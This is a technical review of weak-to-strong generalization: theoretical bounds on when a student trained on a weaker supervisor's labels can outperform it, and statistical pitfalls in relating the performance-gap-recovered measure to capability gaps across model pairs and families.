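*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) treats a pretrained model as a fixed function that turns an input into a list of features. Fine-tuning then learns a fairly simple function of those features, often just a weighted sum. A student is stronger if its features make the task easier to express as such a function. A larger network or more pretraining data can lead to better features, but neither is part of the definition.

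Their main result is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

where the disagreement is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Training and testing both use squared error.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Weighted sums of fixed features meet this condition.
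- One function in the set gives the correct answer for every input.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's, as it could with unlimited labels.

The supervisor can be any function at all.

The proof is geometric. Each function is treated as a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the functions. The student's possible functions form a convex region that contains the correct function, and training puts the student at the point of the region nearest the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the correct function must then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, moving the student slightly towards the correct function would keep it in the region and bring it closer to the supervisor, so it couldn't have been at the nearest point. In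 a triangle, the square of the side opposite such an angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. The supervisor's error is therefore at least the student's error plus the disagreement between student and supervisor.

For example, suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely and the student can learn any straight line.

| Input | Correct answer | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
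| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The student's answers lie on the straight line that best fits the supervisor's answers. The supervisor is off by 2, 1 and 2, so its mean squared error is (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3. The student differs from the supervisor by 1, 2 and 1, so their disagreement, measured the same way, is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. The student is off by 1 on every answer, so its error is 1. It copies the supervisor's tendency to answer too high but not the zigzag in the supervisor's answers, which a straight line can't reproduce.

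Here the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the disagreement between them, as it always is when the student's set contains every weighted sum of its features. With other convex sets, the error can fall by more than the disagreement. Suppose a student can only give answers between 0 and 1, the correct answer is 0.5 and the supervisor's answer is 2. The student will answer 1. The squared disagreement is 1, but the squared error falls by 2, from 2.25 to 0.25.

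An experimenter can calculate the disagreement without correct labels, but only after training the student, so it doesn't help in choosing pairs of models beforehand. The disagreement also indicates an improvement only if the student can represent the correct function. If the supervisor's answers of 3, 1 and 5 had been correct, the disagreement would still be 2, but the student would be worse than its supervisor by 2. Charikar and colleagues saw this in simulations when they swapped the roles of the two models.

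They also prove a version of the result for a student that can only approximate the correct function and has limited labels. If the best function in the student's set has an error of ε, which corresponds to the strong ceiling, the bound on the student's error gains a term proportional to √ε. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them requires 16 times as many labels.

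To test the theory on real data, Charikar and colleagues used MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules, as the student. The supervisors were two-layer models of eight widths, and the task was to predict chemical properties. Each student's gain over its supervisor was close to the disagreement between them, but was sometimes smaller. On one dataset, the widest supervisor's error minus the disagreement was 0.90, while the student's actual error was 1.07. The same calculation still identified the best of the eight students, but it required correct labels to measure the supervisors' errors.

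Another of their simulations shows why they define strength by features rather than network size. With plenty of pretraining data, an eight-layer network was stronger than a two-layer one. When they cut the data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each, the two-layer network learned better features, and the eight-layer network lost accuracy by departing from the two-layer network's predictions.

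*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a looser relationship for classification, where a model outputs probabilities. The student's error can be higher or lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Disagreement therefore limits how much the student can improve on the supervisor but doesn't guarantee any improvement.

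### More random features

A random-feature network has a first layer of fixed random weights. Training adjusts only how much each of that layer's outputs counts towards the answer. The network's width is the number of these outputs.

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) define strength as width alone. The student is infinitely wide. The supervisor has limited width but is otherwise trained perfectly, so all its error comes from having too few features. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, they find that the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.01. They show that some tasks reach this limit, assuming that their formulas approximate the random networks well, which their simulations support.

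The limit also applies to PGR. A student this wide would eventually have no error if trained on correct labels, so its PGR, measured with squared error, can't exceed 1 minus the supervisor's error. That maximum is 0.9 for a supervisor with an error of 0.1 and 0.5 for one with an error of 0.5.

Width isn't enough to produce any of this improvement, because the student also has to stop training early. It learns each component of the supervisor's answers at a different speed, and after time t it has learned the fraction

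1 − e^(−speed × t)

With speeds of 1 and 0.01, the student has learned 99% of the first component and 5% of the second by t = 5. This is a good time to stop if the task depends on the first component and the supervisor's mistakes are mostly in the second. With unlimited training, the student learns both components fully and reproduces the supervisor exactly. The gap in width is the same whether the student improves greatly on the supervisor or not at all.

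*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) calls the student in its analysis intentionally "weaker" than its teacher, because the student trains for fewer steps or stops early. The shorter training filters out some of the teacher's noise.

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) let both models vary in width, amount of data and ridge penalty, which discourages large weights and so makes a model less likely to fit noise in its labels. If the supervisor's settings are optimal, the student's error can't fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's as the amount of data grows. If those settings aren't optimal and most of the supervisor's error comes from noise, a student with the right width and penalty always achieves a faster rate. The student can reach the best possible rate even when the supervisor's error doesn't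 fall with more data. A supervisor can therefore be weak because of poor tuning as well as limited capacity.

### Regularisation and prior knowledge

The ridge penalty is one form of regularisation, the general name for methods that stop a model from fitting its training labels too closely. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that better regularisation can make up the student's whole advantage. In their first model, supervisor and student use the same features in linear regression and differ only in their penalties and training examples. The best penalty for the supervisor is

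noise variance × number of features / number of training examples

With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty is below 0.25. The supervisor's weights then contain too much noise, and a student with a suitable penalty of its own can remove some of it. A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a limited range to do better, and for some supervisors no penalty works.

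In the second model, pretraining has taught the student which combination of features is likely to matter, and the penalty is weaker for that combination. The benefit is proportional to the square of that combination's correlation with the correct one, so a correlation of 0.5 brings a quarter of the benefit of a perfect correlation. With a high enough correlation, the student can outperform even a supervisor with the best possible penalty.

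Moniri and Hassani's third model divides a task into an easy part and a hard part. In their example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, the easy part is vocabulary and grammar, which are specific to the language, and the hard part is logical reasoning, which is useful in many tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student already knows the hard part from pretraining, so it can learn the easy part from the supervisor and combine the two. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student's weights reflect both parts after one training step, but they don't prove how much its error falls. They also note that too much training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard part.

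### A nonlinear student

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) models the stronger student as a network that can use information its supervisor can't. The supervisor is a linear network, and the student is a two-layer network with a ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero.

Each input contains noise and signals that indicate its class. An easy signal always has the same sign for a given class, but a hard signal can be positive or negative. The supervisor is a linear network, so if the positive version of a hard signal raises its score for a class, the negative version lowers that score by the same amount. It is right half the time on inputs with only hard signals. If these make up 10% of all inputs, even the best supervisor gets at least 5% of all inputs wrong. The student can use one ReLU unit to detect the positive version and another to detect the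 negative one, so it can classify every input correctly.

A student with this ability may not learn to use it. It needs enough inputs that contain both the easy and the hard signal, so that it can learn what the hard signal means from labels the supervisor can get right using the easy one. When data is scarce relative to the noise, the student can still reach a low error if it has enough examples, but with too few it memorises noise and does badly. Oh and colleagues prove that with abundant data, the student's error can come close to zero early in training. In their experiments, training the student further, until it fitted every weak label, brought its error back close to the supervisor's.

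### Improvement without a more capable student

In Moniri and Hassani's first model, the student has the same features as its supervisor but a better penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi remove that advantage too in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their supervisor and student can both learn any weighted sum of the same features, and both use the smallest weights that fit their training labels exactly. The supervisor learns from noisy correct labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's answers on new inputs. The student can still outperform the supervisor, provided it has fewer labels than there are features.

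In an example with two features, the first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The correct weights are 1 and 0, but the supervisor's are 1 and 2. Each weight adds the square of its mistake, times the feature's variance, to the error. The supervisor's second weight is off by 2 and its first is correct, so its error is 1 × 2² = 4.

Suppose the student sees one input, with feature values 3 and 1, which the supervisor labels 5. The student uses the smallest weights that give 5, which are 1.5 and 0.5, and its error is 9 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.5² = 2.5. If the feature values are 3 and −1 instead, the label is 1, the student's weights are 0.3 and −0.1, and its error is 4.42. The average of the two errors is 3.46, which is lower than the supervisor's error of 4. A student that sees both inputs can work out the supervisor's weights exactly, so its error is also 4.

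The student improves on its supervisor because it has too few labels to copy it. With one label, the student relies mostly on the feature that varies more, and the supervisor's mistake is in the other feature. If all features have the same variance, the student loses useful information and mistakes in equal proportion, so it can't improve on its supervisor.

Zeinalpour and Najafi work out how many labels a student needs to overtake its supervisor when the features' variances fall off as a power of their rank. In one simulation with 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 examples, students needed about 17 labels. When the variances fell off faster, they needed about 38. When the supervisor's training labels were noisier, students did better than the supervisor with one or two labels, worse with slightly more, and better again from about 29. A student with 400 or more labels always copies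 the supervisor exactly.

A student can therefore beat its supervisor without a capability gap, at least in this linear model. PGR doesn't suit such a case because its denominator could be about zero. This would happen if the strong ceiling came from training on as many correct labels as the supervisor had, with the same noise, since the ceiling would then equal the supervisor's score on average. A real experiment could test for this effect by training a fresh copy of the weak model on the supervisor's labels. If the copy beats the supervisor, the improvement can't come from a difference in pretrained ability.

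But the student does need extra capacity when the supervisor's features can't express the task. In a second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi remove the noise and give the supervisor too few random features. The student can then outperform its supervisor only if it has more features, and even then it doesn't always. In one configuration, where the supervisor has 16 features and the student has 320, their formulas predict that the student does better with roughly 45 to 143 labels or with more than about 650, but not with 300.

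### Estimating these quantities for language models

Disagreement is the easiest of these quantities to measure in real models. Burns and colleagues measured how often their students and supervisors agreed, and Yao, Yang and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2 and Pythia models. Neither study used the squared-error setting in which disagreement guarantees a gain.

Features are harder to assess because their usefulness depends on the task. An experimenter who has correct labels can assess them with a linear probe, as Yao, Wang and colleagues did in their checkpoint experiments. They attribute the earliest students' failure to features that weren't yet aligned with the task, and the later plateau to noise in the weak labels. If they are right, improving the student's features further would have made little difference.

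The width of a random-feature network has no exact equivalent in a language model, because pretraining changes the features and a parameter count doesn't show how many of them are useful. The variances in Zeinalpour and Najafi's first model would be easier to estimate, since this requires only a model's features on unlabelled text. Zeinalpour and Najafi tested their predictions on simulated data, but they point out that the students in Busbridge and colleagues' distillation experiments also lost their advantage when given too many labels.

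*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) comes closest to a theory-based measure of the gap that works on real language models. It measures how well the student's features can express what the supervisor's features miss. In this theory, a large value is bad because it means the student can represent more of the supervisor's mistakes. The calculation needs no correct labels, so in principle an experimenter could do it before training the student.

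The measure correlated strongly with students' results in three sets of experiments, including one in which 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B and the whole student was fine-tuned. Each set used one student with many supervisors, so the correlation shows that the measure can help choose a supervisor for a given student, but not that it predicts what happens when the student gets stronger.

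## Why the trend depends on the axis and on which model is varied

An experimenter can widen a capability gap by choosing a stronger student or a weaker supervisor. If PGR depended only on the gap, both changes would move it in the same direction. In the GPT-4 family experiments, both changes lowered PGR on chess puzzles, but on the language tasks a stronger student raised PGR and a weaker supervisor lowered it.

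### Testing whether the gap is enough

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the two patterns. A model's level is how many orders of magnitude its pretraining compute is above some starting point, and the gap is the student's level minus the supervisor's.

| Supervisor | Student | Gap | PGR, language pattern | PGR, chess pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
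| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last two pairs have the same gap. Their PGRs are equal in the chess pattern but 0.20 apart in the language pattern. Someone who ran only the first two language experiments would conclude that PGR rises with the gap, and someone who ran only the first and last would conclude that it falls.

To explain why bootstrapping helped mainly on chess, Burns and colleagues say that PGR on the other tasks rises or stays roughly constant as the supervisor-student gap grows. On the language tasks, this is true only when the gap grows because the student gets larger.

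Rescaling the compute axis can't make PGR depend on the gap alone. On any continuous scale that rises with compute, moving a supervisor and its student up by one point each leaves the gap unchanged. But both models now have more compute, so PGR on the language tasks is higher. This argument assumes that the language trends also hold for models of intermediate size. It also applies to any other measure that ranks the models as compute does, such as a capability index within one family.

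The chess results agree with the rule only in direction. A stricter test would compare two pairs with equal gaps at different levels, for example by giving both models in the second pair ten times as much compute as their counterparts in the first. If only the gap matters, the two pairs should have the same PGR.

This test needs at least two supervisors and two students, but many studies vary only the supervisor or only the student. Liu and Alahi kept the student fixed, so the decline in PGR they found could reflect either the wider gap or worse supervisors. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has the same limitation, even though it used up to 150 supervisors for one student.

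### Separating the gap from the two levels

Running a full grid of pairs and entering the supervisor's level, the student's level and the gap into a linear regression might seem to settle how much each matters. It can't, because the gap is exactly the difference between the other two. Take these four constructed pairs:

| Supervisor | Student | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.35 |
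| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.45 |

Three different equations fit all four perfectly:

PGR = 0.10 × supervisor + 0.05 × student

PGR = 0.15 × supervisor + 0.05 × gap

PGR = 0.15 × student − 0.10 × gap

A wider gap has no effect of its own in the first equation, raises PGR in the second and lowers it in the third. More data wouldn't help choose between the equations, because all three give the same PGR for every possible pair of supervisor and student.

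For the four pairs, the second equation gives the effect of widening the gap by strengthening the student while the supervisor stays the same. The third gives the effect of widening it by weakening the supervisor while the student stays the same. Neither gives the effect of the gap alone, because changing the gap requires changing at least one of the models.

Statisticians who study disease rates have the same problem with age, period (calendar year) and cohort (birth year). Age is calendar year minus birth year, just as the gap is the student's level minus the supervisor's. If a disease becomes steadily more common, the cause could be something about recent years or about people born more recently, and both explanations fit a linear model equally well. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* shows that adding any number to the slopes for age and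 birth year and subtracting it from the slope for calendar year leaves the fit unchanged. The three PGR equations differ in exactly this way, with the gap corresponding to age, the supervisor to birth year and the student to calendar year.

Some quantities are the same in every version of the fit. Rosenberg and Miranda-Filho (2024), in *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research*, recommend one such quantity, net drift, which is the sum of the slopes for calendar year and birth year. It describes how rates change over time among people of the same age. The equivalent here is the change in PGR when both models move up one level and the gap stays the same. This change is 0.15 in all three equations, but it would be zero if the gap alone determined PGR.

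A full grid can also reveal bends in the effects. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that only the straight-line parts of the three effects are inseparable, which statisticians have known since at least 1983. Suppose PGR drops by 0.20 whenever the gap reaches 4. In the table, this changes only the pair with supervisor 1 and student 5, from 0.35 to 0.15. Replacing student 4 with student 5 then lowers PGR by 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 under supervisor 1 but still raises it by 0.05 under supervisor 2. No combination of straight-line effects can produce that difference. A single odd pair could be chance, but in a larger grid the drop would begin at the same gap for every supervisor.

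Two measures can also be hard to separate when they are merely correlated. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all 25 teacher-student pairings of five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Unlike in fine-tuning on weak labels, the student writes its own solutions, and a teacher already trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning scores every token. Size and error rate were almost perfectly negatively correlated among these teachers (−0.9999), so the experiment couldn't show which of them affected the student.

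Unlike the gap, a teacher's score isn't fixed by arithmetic. Bao and colleagues added teachers that scored lower than their size would suggest, which let them estimate the two effects separately. They then checked the result with a 3B teacher taken a tenth of the way through its reinforcement learning. The student in each row is the 7B model, and its score is the best it reached during training.

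| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's best score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, fully trained | 63.6% | 77.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3B, partly trained | 66.0% | 73.8% | 7.8 points |
| 3B, fully trained | 73.6% | 80.3% | 6.7 points |

The student did worse with the partly trained 3B teacher than with the 1.5B teacher, even though the 3B teacher is closer to the student on two axes, parameters and accuracy.

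Bao and colleagues conclude that when teachers have the same score, smaller ones are better. But a larger model needs less reinforcement learning to reach that score, so the student may have benefited from the smaller teacher's extra training rather than its size. Bao and colleagues also ran each pair only once, within a single model family. Still, the 3.7-point difference is large compared with the errors of their fitted formula, which predicted the partly trained teacher's result to within 0.3 points.

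### Pooling model families

Researchers who want more pairs often combine several model families in one graph. In the next constructed example, every student has 8 billion parameters.

| Family | Supervisor | Size ratio | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4B | 2 | 0.30 |
| A | 2B | 4 | 0.20 |
| A | 1B | 8 | 0.10 |
| B | 1B | 8 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5B | 16 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.25B | 32 | 0.50 |

In both families, PGR falls by 0.10 each time the size ratio doubles, but a straight line fitted to all six pairs rises by 0.08 per doubling. The pooled line rises because family B has both wider gaps and higher PGRs, perhaps because its developer trained the models on more text.

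This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes an artificial dataset in which study hours and grades have a correlation of 0.63 overall but about −0.96 within each group of students.

Giving each family its own intercept in the regression recovers the decline of 0.10 in the table, because both families have the same slope. Real families may have different slopes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* finds that families differ in how much capability they gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Estimating a separate slope for each family is difficult because a developer typically releases only three to five sizes.

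Model families can have opposite trends. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) tested models on questions containing negation. Without worked examples in the prompt, larger models did worse in three of the four families, so an average over the families would describe none of them well. With examples that included step-by-step reasoning, larger models consistently did better.

A trend fitted across model families can also depend heavily on which models are included. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined why small language-model agents repeat a call they have just seen fail. The larger model in a family was less prone to this, but models of similar size from different families could differ widely. A line fitted to all the models predicted that the effect would vanish at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moved that point to between 20 and 79 billion. The paper reports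 the figure only to argue against relying on it, and bases its claim about size on the comparisons within families.

A large effect of model family doesn't prove that size is unimportant. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) attributes 56.8% of the variance in its results to family, but three of its families contained only one model, which inflates that share. The problem is worse in weak-to-strong studies that use one pair from each family, because they can't separate the effect of family from that of the capability gap at all.

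### Rescaling and reordering

Changing a graph's axis can alter the distances between models or put the models in a different order. The constructed table shows both effects. In it, one supervisor with 1 billion parameters and 60% accuracy labels data for three students from different generations, with A the newest and C the oldest.

| Student | Size ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Strong ceiling | Accuracy gap | Student's score | PGR |
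|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.48 | 90% | 30 points | 69% | 0.30 |
| B | 10 | 1.00 | 80% | 20 points | 70% | 0.50 |
| C | 30 | 1.48 | 70% | 10 points | 67% | 0.70 |

PGR rises quickly and then more slowly when plotted against the size ratio. Plotting it against the logarithm of the ratio makes the curve almost straight, but PGR still rises from A to C. Plotting it against the accuracy gap reverses the order of the students, so the same three PGRs fall steeply as the gap widens.

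The students' own scores differ by only three points. Most of the variation in PGR comes from the ceilings, which determine its denominator.

Rescaling the axis keeps the models in order, but it can reorder the gaps between them unless either the supervisor or the student stays the same. For example, a 1B supervisor and a 3B student differ by 2 billion parameters, while an 8B supervisor and a 14B student differ by 6 billion. The second gap is three times as wide by subtraction but narrower by ratio, at 1.75 compared with 3. A graph of many different pairs can therefore show opposite trends on a linear and a logarithmic axis.

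Changing the axis reorders models more often when the measures agree less closely. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* reduced the benchmark scores of 77 base models to a few underlying dimensions. One general dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and two more, related to reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. Two models will probably keep their order on most tests if they are far apart on the general dimension, but they could easily swap places on a coding task if they are close together on it.

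The measure of success on the vertical axis can also change how models rank. Goel and colleagues had language models judge other models' written answers, and the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. A 72B Qwen judge marked 71% of a 7B Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a 70B Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. A weak-to-strong study that relied on this judge could misidentify the better student.

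### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated at length whether a striking trend was real or came from the choice of measure. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly above a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness came from measures such as accuracy, which can make steady progress look like a jump (recounted in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025).

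A ten-token answer that has to match exactly shows how this can happen. If a model gets each token right with independent probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 raises the success rate from 0.1% to 2.8% and then to 35%. Per-token accuracy improves steadily, but the exact-match score looks flat before it rises sharply. A strict pass mark has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a score rises smoothly with model size, but the result switches abruptly from failure to success when the score crosses the threshold.

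In these examples, the measure changes the shape of the curve but not the order of the models. The dispute therefore shows why a sudden drop in PGR at some gap may be partly an artefact of the measure, but it gives no reason to think that a smoother measure would turn a falling trend into a rising one.

Later work hasn't fully supported either side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested model checkpoints from different stages of pretraining on two multiple-choice exams. Instead of accuracy, it measured the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). Performance still improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain point. The study also plotted performance against loss instead of model size, which can change the order of the models.

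*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* compared many more models than a single family contains and found that some abilities thought to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve. With fewer models, the data points can be so widely spaced that a steep but continuous rise looks like a jump.

The number of training runs also matters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models repeatedly with different random seeds, including on an addition task, and the runs fell into separate clusters of success and failure. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, instead of exact matching, so thresholds can't explain all of the suddenness.

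*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) raises a different objection, that a measure must also reflect whether the model has mastered the task. For someone who needs a correct sum, exact matching may be the right measure even though its curve is less smooth. Similarly, accuracy in percentage points may distort distances between models in weak-to-strong results, but it is still the natural choice for someone who wants to know how many answers will be wrong.

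*From Approximation to Emergence* considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds across different measures, prompts and subsets of the data. Similarly, a claim about the capability gap should hold on more than one axis, and whether the gap is widened by using a weaker supervisor or a stronger student.

### What a study should report

Few experimenters will have room to plot their results against every axis. They can still publish the numbers that would let others do it:

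- The exact models. This means each model's family, release and training stage, its total and active parameters, and the number of tokens in its pretraining. Readers can then estimate compute and check whether a trend holds within families.
- Both models' levels, not just the difference or ratio between them. These should include at least one measure of performance, such as task accuracy or a dated general rating, alongside size or compute.
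- The raw scores behind every PGR: the supervisor's, the student's before and after training, and the strong ceiling. In the table of three generations, these would show at once that the students finished almost level.
- Results for every pair in the grid, including pairs that failed or that the experimenters left out of their averages.
- The number of weak labels, the training method and the rule for stopping, since each can change the trend while the models stay the same.
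- The number of test examples and the result of each training run.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) follows part of this list. It reports accuracy alongside PGR for four pairs of Llama and Mistral models. Where the supervisor outperforms the strong ceiling, it treats PGR as invalid, and without the accuracies readers would know only that a value was missing.

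Individual runs matter because an average can be a value that no run produced. If three runs have a PGR of 0.1 and three have 0.7, the mean is 0.4. If a wider gap leaves both values unchanged but raises the number of poor runs from three to four, the mean falls to 0.3, which looks like a gradual decline in every student. The separate results would show that training works as well as before when it succeeds, but succeeds less often.
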